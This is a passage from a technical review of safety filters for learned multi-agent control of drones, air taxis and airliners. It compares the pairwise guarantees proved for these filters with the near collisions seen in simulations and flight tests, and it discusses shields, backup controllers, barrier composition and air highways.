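The full method's 25 runs in the merging scenario, at about 450 seconds each, total roughly 11,300 seconds of flight. If each second is counted once, 0.021% is two or three seconds, which at one-second resolution can involve at most three runs. If each second is counted separately for each of the 28 pairs, 0.021% is about 66 seconds, which could be spread over all 25 runs. The study does not specify which method it uses, so the share of runs with a near collision could be anything from 4% to 100%.

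Multiplying the percentages by the travel time can still make them more comparable, by giving the near-collision time per trip. In the merging scenario, this time is about a quarter as long with the full method as with the policy trained with neither. In the crossing scenario, it is about a third shorter, entirely because the trips are shorter.

The same calculation explains an odd result for crowding. In the merging scenario, taxis are crowded for a larger share of each trip under the full method (3.2%) than under the policy trained with neither (2.4%), although the penalty is meant to reduce crowding. But trips are shorter under the full method, so crowded time per trip is slightly lower, at 14 seconds (3.2% of 450.5) compared with 16 (2.4% of 675.6). The other policy has the lower percentage because its taxis spend longer in the air, presumably much of it circling away from the others.

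#### What the crowding penalty contributes

The evidence for the crowding penalty was weak with drones but is stronger with air taxis. In the crossing scenario, the policy trained with the filter but without the penalty had more than twice the near-collision percentage of the full method. It also did worse than the policy trained without a filter, and it had the most crowding in both scenarios.

One explanation is that a policy trained with the filter learns to fly close to others and rely on the filter to resolve the resulting conflicts. This is fairly harmless for drones, which can brake to a hover, but an air taxi with two neighbours may have no safe manoeuvre left. The study does not test this explanation or report the spread of the air taxi results.

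The simulated taxis also follow the equations used to compute the filter, and Choi and colleagues describe no wind or sensor error in the tests. They present the simulations as a guide to emergencies in which central traffic control fails during congestion, and they expect a normal traffic system to be safer and more efficient.

### A learned filter among thunderstorms

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and elsewhere, tested a related design on a different aviation problem in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with MAF-Net for Safe Trajectory Planning*. They simulated airliners that have to find their way around moving storms, and did include errors in the aircraft's motion. The aircraft fly at 400 knots, must stay 5 nautical miles apart and can change heading by up to 30 degrees every 12 seconds.

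Their filter is a neural network, trained before the policy is, that imitates a simple rule. The rule divides the possible headings into twelve sectors and classifies each as unsafe, safe and towards the exit, or safe but off course. If the policy proposes an unsafe heading, the network is meant to replace it with the nearest safe one. The filter is not based on reachability analysis, so unlike the Berkeley and MIT filter, it has no safety guarantee even for two aircraft.

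With eight aircraft and 100 runs, the results were:

| Method | Too close to another aircraft | Too close to a storm | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional path planner | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Learned policy without the filter | 0% | 5% | 95% |
| Learned policy with the filter | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The learned policy already kept the aircraft apart without the filter, so this test can't show whether the filter prevents conflicts between aircraft. The only improvement is in avoiding storms. If the percentages are shares of runs, one run failed with the filter and five failed without it. If the two methods were equally safe, a difference at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in five. The filter was also used during training in only one of the two cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect in flight.

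Pang and colleagues then made the distance covered in each step vary at random. The filter tolerated moderate variation, but performance fell quickly beyond that. With a standard deviation of half the normal step, or about 0.7 nautical miles, 1.5% of cases ended too close to another aircraft and 3% too close to a storm. With twice that variation, the figures rose to 7.5% and 17.5%, and only 75% reached their goals.

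In the same experiment, 1% ended too close to another aircraft in a case with no random variation, compared with 0% in the main results. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 37% chance of no failures in 100 independent runs.

The researchers also tested up to 45 aircraft, 99% of which reached their goals. But they enlarged the airspace as they added aircraft, so traffic was less dense with 45 aircraft (one per 8,000 square nautical miles) than with eight (one per 5,000). The larger test shows that the software can run many aircraft at once, but not that it can handle denser traffic.

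### Flights with real drones

Flight tests can reveal errors that a simulator shares with the filter, such as ignoring the time a drone takes to tilt. But flight tests are slow to repeat, so there are usually few runs.

An earlier design from Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories flew on six Crazyflies. In *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning*, Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues (2023) trained a policy with a single drone among fixed obstacles and left all coordination to a central filter. For every command, the filter predicts the next second of flight for all six drones and changes their planned accelerations as little as possible to keep them apart. It treats errors in position and motion as random, and limits the estimated risk of collision to 1% per pair over that second. A further condition, from reachability analysis,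 makes it unlikely that the plan ends in a state from which a collision is unavoidable.

The six drones flew at the same height in a 3-by-3-metre space with seven obstacles. The filter took at most 0.06 seconds to run, within the 0.1 seconds between commands, and no two drones collided.

Safaoui and colleagues also replaced the learned policy with a controller that heads straight for the goal and flew the drones again. They kept the same filter, so the comparison isolates the policy's effect. The drones remained safe but took much longer, and one typically got stuck between two obstacles and never reached its goal. The published snapshots end at 21 seconds for the learned policy and 70 seconds for the simple controller.

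A simulation with one drone isolates the filter's effect. With the learned policy alone, the drone hit an obstacle or left the permitted area from some starting positions. With the filter, it did neither, but from just under 2% of starting positions it deadlocked and failed to reach its goal within 80 seconds. Without the filter, it would have collided or taken a detour in those cases.

Choi and colleagues also kept the filter on for both policies in their three-drone flights. They report one time for each policy, 12.95 seconds for the full method and 25.29 seconds for the policy trained without the filter or a safety penalty, but not how many flights they made. Without results from repeated flights, readers cannot tell how often the slower policy would miss a waypoint and need a second pass.

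Simulations of the same course suggest that the difference in the flight was unusually large. Over 100 simulated runs, the mean travel time was 16.91 seconds for the full method and 19.08 seconds for the policy trained without the filter or penalty. The full method's time was thus 11% shorter in simulation, compared with 49% shorter in the flight. The flight time runs until the last drone finishes, whereas the simulated time is an average, so a single second pass has more effect on the flight result.

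The flights show that the double-integrator model was good enough for real drones to complete the course under the filter. The required separation of half a metre is more than five times a Crazyflie's 9-centimetre diameter, which leaves room for some tracking error before the drones touch. The researchers publish the flight paths but not the smallest separation, so it's unclear how much of that room the drones used.

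The setup also removed several difficulties that vehicles would face outside a laboratory. Cameras on the ground measured the drones' positions 100 times a second, so the drones did not have to sense this information themselves. All three policies ran on one laptop, so the flights did not test coordination over an unreliable radio link. The flights also did not include fixed-wing aircraft, which had near collisions in the simulations even with the filter on.

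## Stating what is guaranteed and under which assumptions

The simulated air taxis had near collisions even with a verified filter on board. The proof behind the filter covers two aircraft that start far enough apart and update their actions continuously. The simulations had up to 16 aircraft and one command per second, so the near collisions do not contradict the proof. A passenger told only that the system was "verified" would expect more than was proved, so a safety claim has to state which aircraft will stay apart and under what conditions.

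### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A team of vehicles can be "safe" in several senses. The table gives the status of each safety claim for the design in the Berkeley and MIT study.

| Claim | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents stay apart | Proved, on conditions | Safety value function and barrier condition |
| One agent can avoid all its neighbours | Proved for uncrowded states, once the roles in Proposition 1 are corrected | Proposition 1 |
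| The whole group stays apart | Open. Drone tests support it, air taxi tests contradict it | 25 clean runs with eight drones; near collisions in both air taxi scenarios |
| The group also finishes its task | Open, with partial support from tests | All eight drones reached their goals, but six drones with shared waypoints reached 2.42 of 3 on average |

A guarantee that each agent can be protected individually is weaker than a guarantee that all agents can be protected together. In the lane trap, drones A and C fly towards B from either side. B can protect A by moving right or protect C by moving left, but no joint manoeuvre protects all three drones.

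Proposition 1 shows that suitable actions exist, but the filter handles only the most urgent neighbour and so may not find them.

The safety guarantee does not cover task completion. Drones that hover forever in gridlock, for example, still maintain their separation. The barrier condition limits how fast the safety margin shrinks but contains no term for the goal, so a better filter would not by itself prove that any drone reaches its goal.

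### Writing the pairwise claim

For the drones, a full statement of what the theory proves could read like this:

The cooperative filter keeps two drones at least 0.5 metres apart in the horizontal plane for as long as both run it continuously on the same data and each drone's filter handles the other drone. This guarantee assumes that the drones obey the double-integrator equations within the stated limits on speed and acceleration, and that they start inside their pairwise safe set.

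The condition that each filter handles the other drone matters most in traffic. If a third drone becomes more urgent for one of the two, that drone's filter switches to it, and the guarantee for the original pair no longer applies, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The study's crowding figure for six drones with shared waypoints, 15.1%, suggests how often this could happen. Many of those instances were harmless, but the pairwise proof alone does not show which ones.

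The guarantee is also restricted to the horizontal plane. Choi and colleagues list three-dimensional flight as a future extension, and in their simulations they avoid the question by putting outbound traffic at a separate altitude.

A claim of guaranteed separation is meaningless unless it states the distance, because that distance is chosen beforehand and the proof takes it as given. For air taxis, Choi and colleagues found no single global standard, so they chose 1,500 feet because it matches NASA's corridor design and balances collision risk against efficiency.

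### When an assumption fails

Each condition in the claim can fail in its own way, and a reviewer can look for most of the failures before an accident.

| Assumption | What breaks | How a reviewer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | The vehicle does not follow the path that the filter predicted | Commanded and measured accelerations differ in the flight logs, especially in hard manoeuvres |
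| Actuator limits | The vehicle cannot brake or turn as hard as the value function requires | Braking tests at full load and low battery fall short of the limits in the model |
| Sensing range | A neighbour appears when it is already too late to avoid it | The range is shorter than the distance at which the filter must act at top speed |
| Cooperation | One vehicle does all the avoiding, in a space computed for two | Separation fails in a simulation that switches off one vehicle's filter |
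| Timing | The vehicles use up their margin between commands | Positions logged more often than the commands show violations that the command log misses |
| Safe starting state | No allowed action satisfies the barrier condition | The margin is already negative when two vehicles first come within range |
| Communications | The two filters work from different data, or from none | Separation fails when testers delay or drop messages |

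The actuator limits deserve particular scrutiny, because a small shortfall can use up the whole separation. Suppose two drones in the lane are closing at 2 metres per second and start braking when their centres are 2.5 metres apart. If each brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared, they stop half a metre apart. If weak batteries reduce each drone's braking by 20%, to 0.4 metres per second squared, they need the full 2.5 metres to stop, so their centres meet.

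That calculation assumes a switching filter, which intervenes only at the edge of the safe set. With a barrier filter at a gain of 1 per second, the drones start braking at 4.5 metres and need a combined deceleration of at most about 0.75 metres per second squared. The weakened drones can still supply 0.8, so the same fault does no harm. The low gain provides a braking reserve that the written claim does not mention. An engineer who later raises the gain to save time would remove that reserve, and the claim would not reflect the change.

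The requirement of a safe starting state applies again whenever an aircraft takes off, joins a corridor or comes into another's range. An operator can enforce it by computing an aircraft's margins with those nearby before releasing it. This checks only pairs, so a new arrival could still create a leaky corner, where an aircraft can avoid each neighbor separately but not all of them at once.

A communications failure can remove more than the proposed actions that the cooperative filter needs. In the Berkeley and MIT study, agents also share positions, speeds and goals with their neighbours. If a radio link carries this information, losing it removes the relative state from which the filter computes the margin. The worst-case filter would not help, because it allows for any behaviour by the neighbour but still needs the neighbour's position. Interference could also affect every vehicle at once,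 which a test that disables one drone at a time would miss.

A reviewer can learn more from a near collision in a simulation. If the pair's margin was negative when the two vehicles first met, the starting state was the cause. If either vehicle had another close neighbour, the cause may be a leaky corner or two filters that were handling different vehicles. If neither applies, the reviewer can repeat the run with ten commands per second instead of one. If the violation disappears, the cause is probably timing. Otherwise, it is probably the value table or the data the filters exchanged. The air taxi simulations use the same equations as the filter, so a wrong dynamics model cannot explain their near collisions.

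### Shields over a model of joint behaviour

A guarantee for the whole team requires a set of joint states from which some allowed joint action always keeps the team inside the set. The states that lie in every pairwise safe set may not form such a set.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compute such a set directly, on a model with finitely many states. One finite automaton describes how joint actions change what the agents observe, and a second describes the safety rule. Combining them gives a game in which an opponent chooses the next observation and the shield then selects an action for every agent. The *winning region* W contains the game states from which the shield can avoid failure forever, whatever the opponent chooses.

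If the proposed joint action leads to a state in W, the shield allows it. Otherwise, the shield substitutes a joint action that leads to a state in W and changes as few agents' actions as possible. A team that starts in W therefore stays in W. This resembles the backward reachable tube, except that the states are discrete and the team's actions are chosen jointly.

In a small example, two agents share a row of six cells, and the automaton records only the distance between them. If they are side by side and one tries to step into the other's cell, the shield makes both stay where they are. It needs no other information about the map.

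The computation needed for a single shield grows quickly with the number of agents. With five possible moves each, four agents have 625 joint actions and eight have 390,625. On their grid maps, the researchers could not compute a single shield for more than two agents. They therefore divided the maps into blocks of three by three cells, each with its own shield. An agent can cross into another block only if its current shield allows it to leave and the other allows it to enter. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

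With this division, four agents trained for 20,000 episodes without a collision in each of two navigation tasks. Unshielded training caused an average of 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other. Dividing the shield sometimes reduced performance. On one two-agent map, the average reward fell from 74 with a single shield to 38 with several, partly because agents can lose time when they change shields. In the harder four-agent task, unshielded agents earned more reward than shielded ones.

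The proof applies to the real system only if the automaton includes every dangerous change that could happen there. An agent on a grid stops at once, but a drone moving at 1 metre per second travels another metre while braking, so a usable model would have to include speed or use cells large enough for the drone to stop in.

The proof for divided shields also assumes that an agent can safely stay in place when its request is refused. An air taxi cannot do this, so each block would have to keep enough space free for it to fly a holding circle.

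### Switching to a backup controller

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) avoids the joint model. It adapts the Simplex architecture, an established pattern in which a verified backup controller can replace an unverified one. Each agent has its own copy of both controllers and switches between them independently.

The agents do not know each other's planned actions, so the method splits each pair's barrier condition in half. If the condition is P·a₁ + Q·a₂ ≤ b, where P and Q are fixed by the current state, agent 1's backup must satisfy P·a₁ ≤ b/2 and agent 2's must satisfy Q·a₂ ≤ b/2, which together imply the original condition.

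If the cooperative filter's condition were split in the same way, neither drone would need the other's proposal, and a policy would gain nothing by leaving the braking to its neighbour. For example, the two lane drones that are 3.5 metres apart need 0.5 metres per second squared of total braking. If drone 1 proposes 0.4 and drone 2 proposes none, the cooperative filter makes drone 2 brake at only 0.05. With the condition split, drone 2 has to brake at 0.25 whatever drone 1 does. The pair then brakes at 0.65 in total, which is more than necessary.

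The switching rule uses a margin h that is positive while two agents can still brake in time:

h = √(4a(d − D)) − c

Here a is the braking limit of each agent, d the distance between two agents, D the required separation and c the closing speed. The decision module multiplies the time between commands by the fastest rate at which h could currently fall. If h is below this product for any neighbour, the backup takes over. The ordinary controller returns only when h exceeds a multiple of this product for every neighbour, which prevents rapid switching.

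The main theorem states that if every agent runs this scheme and every pair starts with h at zero or above, the whole group stays safe. But the lane trap meets this starting condition, and a near collision is still certain. With A and C each 1.3 metres from B, h is 0.26 for both pairs that include B and 0.05 for the pair A and C.

The gap is in the backup controller. With a gain of 1, B's half of the condition with A requires B to accelerate to the right by at least 0.39 metres per second squared, while its half of the condition with C requires at least the same acceleration to the left. No action satisfies both. The proof doesn't show that every backup controller always has a permitted action, so the theorem must also assume this, and the assumption may not hold at leaky corners.

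The remaining conditions are that agents are identical, measure nearby positions and velocities accurately, and make their decisions at the same time, although Mehmood and colleagues say they could relax the last condition. The switching test uses the rate at which h can fall now, but that rate can increase before the next command.

In simulation, fifteen agents following simple flocking rules violated the required separation distance several times before their formation settled at about 40 seconds. From the same starting positions, the version with backups had no violations and settled at about 18 seconds. The backup was in control only 2.47% of the time on average. This comparison is one pair of runs in open space, where an agent between two neighbours can usually dodge sideways, so it offers little evidence about whether agents can get trapped.

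### Barriers that can be satisfied together

The switching theorem lacks a condition guaranteeing that some action always satisfies several barriers at once. *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (Breeden and Panagou, 2022) proves such a condition for vehicles whose controls set their acceleration.

Each barrier has a direction in which an action raises the margin fastest. Two barriers are *non-interfering* if these directions are never more than 90 degrees apart. The designer must also construct each barrier as if the vehicle had weaker controls than it really has. For a vehicle that can accelerate by up to 1 metre per second squared along each of two axes, one suitable reduced set is

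|a_x| + |a_y| ≤ 0.83

If each barrier can be satisfied within the reduced set and the barriers are non-interfering, some action within the full limits satisfies all of them at once.

In one example, a vehicle flies at 1 metre per second straight towards a corner between two walls that meet at about 106 degrees. The barrier for either wall alone lets the vehicle wait until it is 0.29 metres from the corner, because it can slide away from that wall while braking. It cannot slide away from both walls at once, and braking straight takes 0.5 metres, so the two separate barriers allow states from which a crash is certain. Barriers built for the reduced controls take effect at 0.60 metres, which leaves enough room to stop but rules out 0.10 metres of space that a perfect calculation would have left open.

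At a sharper corner of about 77 degrees, the directions are more than 90 degrees apart, and the reduced controls are no longer enough. The barriers then allow a distance of 0.48 metres, slightly less than the vehicle needs to stop.

The condition on angles is very restrictive for vehicles that avoid each other. Distance-based barriers push an agent directly away from each neighbour, so the angle between two pushes equals the angle between the directions to those neighbours. The barriers of three agents are non-interfering only while the agents form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees. The theorem requires this throughout the safe set, so it does not cover three freely moving agents, which can line up. For four agents in a plane, the condition fails in every arrangement except a rectangle.

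When barriers interfere, Breeden and Panagou use an algorithm that finds the states with no permitted action and adds new barriers to exclude them. The new barriers may cause new conflicts, so the algorithm repeats the search. If it stops with a non-empty set, that set is safe for all later time. In their test, a rotating body had to keep a sensitive instrument from pointing in two forbidden directions, and two additional barriers were enough. The algorithm is not guaranteed to end with a useful set in other problems, and looking for conflicts among many agents means searching the large state space that pairwise computation avoids.

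#### One manoeuvre for everyone

Aircraft offer a simpler way to make barriers agree. Squires, Pierpaoli and colleagues (2019), in *Composition of Safety Constraints For Fixed-Wing Collision Avoidance Amidst Limited Communications*, build each barrier from an evasive manoeuvre that an engineer chooses in advance, such as a steady turn. The barrier's value is the smallest margin that would ever occur if the aircraft flew that manoeuvre from now on:

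h(s) = the minimum over all t ≥ 0 of [dist(s(t)) − r], with every aircraft flying the chosen manoeuvre

The safety value function is based on the best available manoeuvre, so this h never exceeds V − r, but h is much easier to compute. For steady turns, a formula gives the minimum without a grid.

Manoeuvres chosen separately for each pair of aircraft can still conflict. In one three-aircraft example, the barrier between aircraft 1 and 2 assumes that both turn right, and the barrier between aircraft 1 and 3 assumes that both turn left. With both barriers at zero, the conditions require aircraft 1 to turn as hard as it can to the right and to the left at the same time, even at minimum speed.

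The remedy is to build every barrier from the same manoeuvre. If all the aircraft fly it for a moment, the rest of their trajectories is part of what the calculation already covered, so the smallest separation cannot be lower. No barrier falls, and the shared manoeuvre therefore satisfies all the conditions together, for any number of aircraft. The filter can instead choose any joint action that meets the conditions and is closer to the proposed actions.

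Mitchell's remedy for leaky corners works the same way. If the drones' shared manoeuvre is to brake to a hover, A would stop 0.3 metres from B in the lane trap, so the barrier is negative and the trap lies outside the safe set.

However, the barrier rejects some harmless states. Suppose two air taxis fly in opposite directions at cruising speed, and each has the other 1 kilometre ahead and 600 metres to its right. If both hold their course, they pass 600 metres apart, which is more than the required 457 metres. If both turned right as hard as they could, they would pass within about 4 metres of each other. A filter based on a shared right turn therefore treats the encounter as unsafe, while one based on a shared left turn accepts it. Corridor designers should choose the manoeuvre and the layout of opposing lanes together.

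The guarantee also needs more information than the pairwise filter does. Squires and colleagues assume that every aircraft can sense the state of every other, and 20 aircraft have 190 barriers to satisfy. Their basic version requires aircraft to exchange control values, but a second version keeps the guarantee without this exchange. Their model assumes aircraft can change speed and turn rate instantly, which air taxis cannot do. In simulation, 20 aircraft whose intended paths would have caused a collision kept their minimum distances.

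Of the methods that leave traffic unrestricted, the shared manoeuvre comes closest to a group guarantee that the drones could use. The team would have to start in a smaller set of states, and the filters would have to enforce the safety constraints for all pairs at once instead of only the most urgent pair.

### Limiting who can meet whom

Air traffic planners can also arrange routes so that conflicts among several vehicles are rare. In free flight, such conflicts arise in unpredictable places and may have no solution. In *Reachability-Based Safety and Goal Satisfaction of Unmanned Aerial Platoons on Air Highways*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2016) therefore put drones on air highways, which are straight segments at a fixed altitude with a set speed and direction. Groups of drones called *platoons* fly along them in formation.

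To place the highways, the researchers assign each point on a map a penalty for flying over it, then compute the paths with the lowest total penalty from an origin to many destinations. In their San Francisco Bay example, the penalty quadruples at each step from water to other land to cities to airports. The paths from Concord share most of their length and separate only near their destinations, so a few highways can serve many trips. The calculation takes about a second, and planners could repeat it when an emergency closes part of the airspace.

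Within this structure, reachability analysis again deals with small groups. The researchers model each drone as a system with several flight modes and report guarantees of safety and of reaching the goal for every change of mode. These guarantees partly address the fourth claim, which is not proved for any of the filters above.

At a single altitude range, the safety guarantee covers only one safety breach per drone. To handle several breaches at once, the drones need more than one altitude range. The structure makes simultaneous breaches much less likely, but the proof is pairwise and does not extend to an arbitrary number of simultaneous conflicts.

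Individual flights also become less efficient, because drones have to follow the highways. Chen and colleagues suggest that free flight may be safe enough over a neighbourhood and structured flight better over a city, but they do not say how dense traffic has to be before structured flight is worthwhile.

The Berkeley and MIT study also has corridors, but they limit encounters much less. Eight taxis from separate routes can reach the merging point almost together, and the learned policy has to coordinate them. A rule that assigned each taxi a time slot at that point would remove some conflicts before the filter had to handle them, but it would cause delays and require a scheduler that still works when traffic control fails.

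### The two-aircraft premise in aviation

Like the pairwise filter, TCAS handles conflicts between only two aircraft and relies on earlier planning to prevent conflicts among three or more. According to Choi and colleagues, its successor, ACAS X, relies on the same assumption, although it combines live sensor data with a model of how an encounter may develop under uncertainty.

This arrangement divides one safety claim between two layers. The planning layer must limit each encounter to two aircraft, and the avoidance system must resolve those encounters. A reviewer can examine each part separately, as long as the planning layer satisfies the avoidance system's assumptions.

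In the layered design, the learned policy satisfies the assumption behind the safety guarantee only most of the time. How often it fails depends on the conflict range used to count crowding, and the study doesn't give this range for the 1,500-foot separation in its traffic simulations. A reviewer would need the range before comparing the learned layer with a conventional planner.

The claim about the whole group therefore has to combine the pairwise proof with a measured failure rate. The proof still holds when the policy changes, but testers would have to measure the failure rate again whenever retraining changed the policy.
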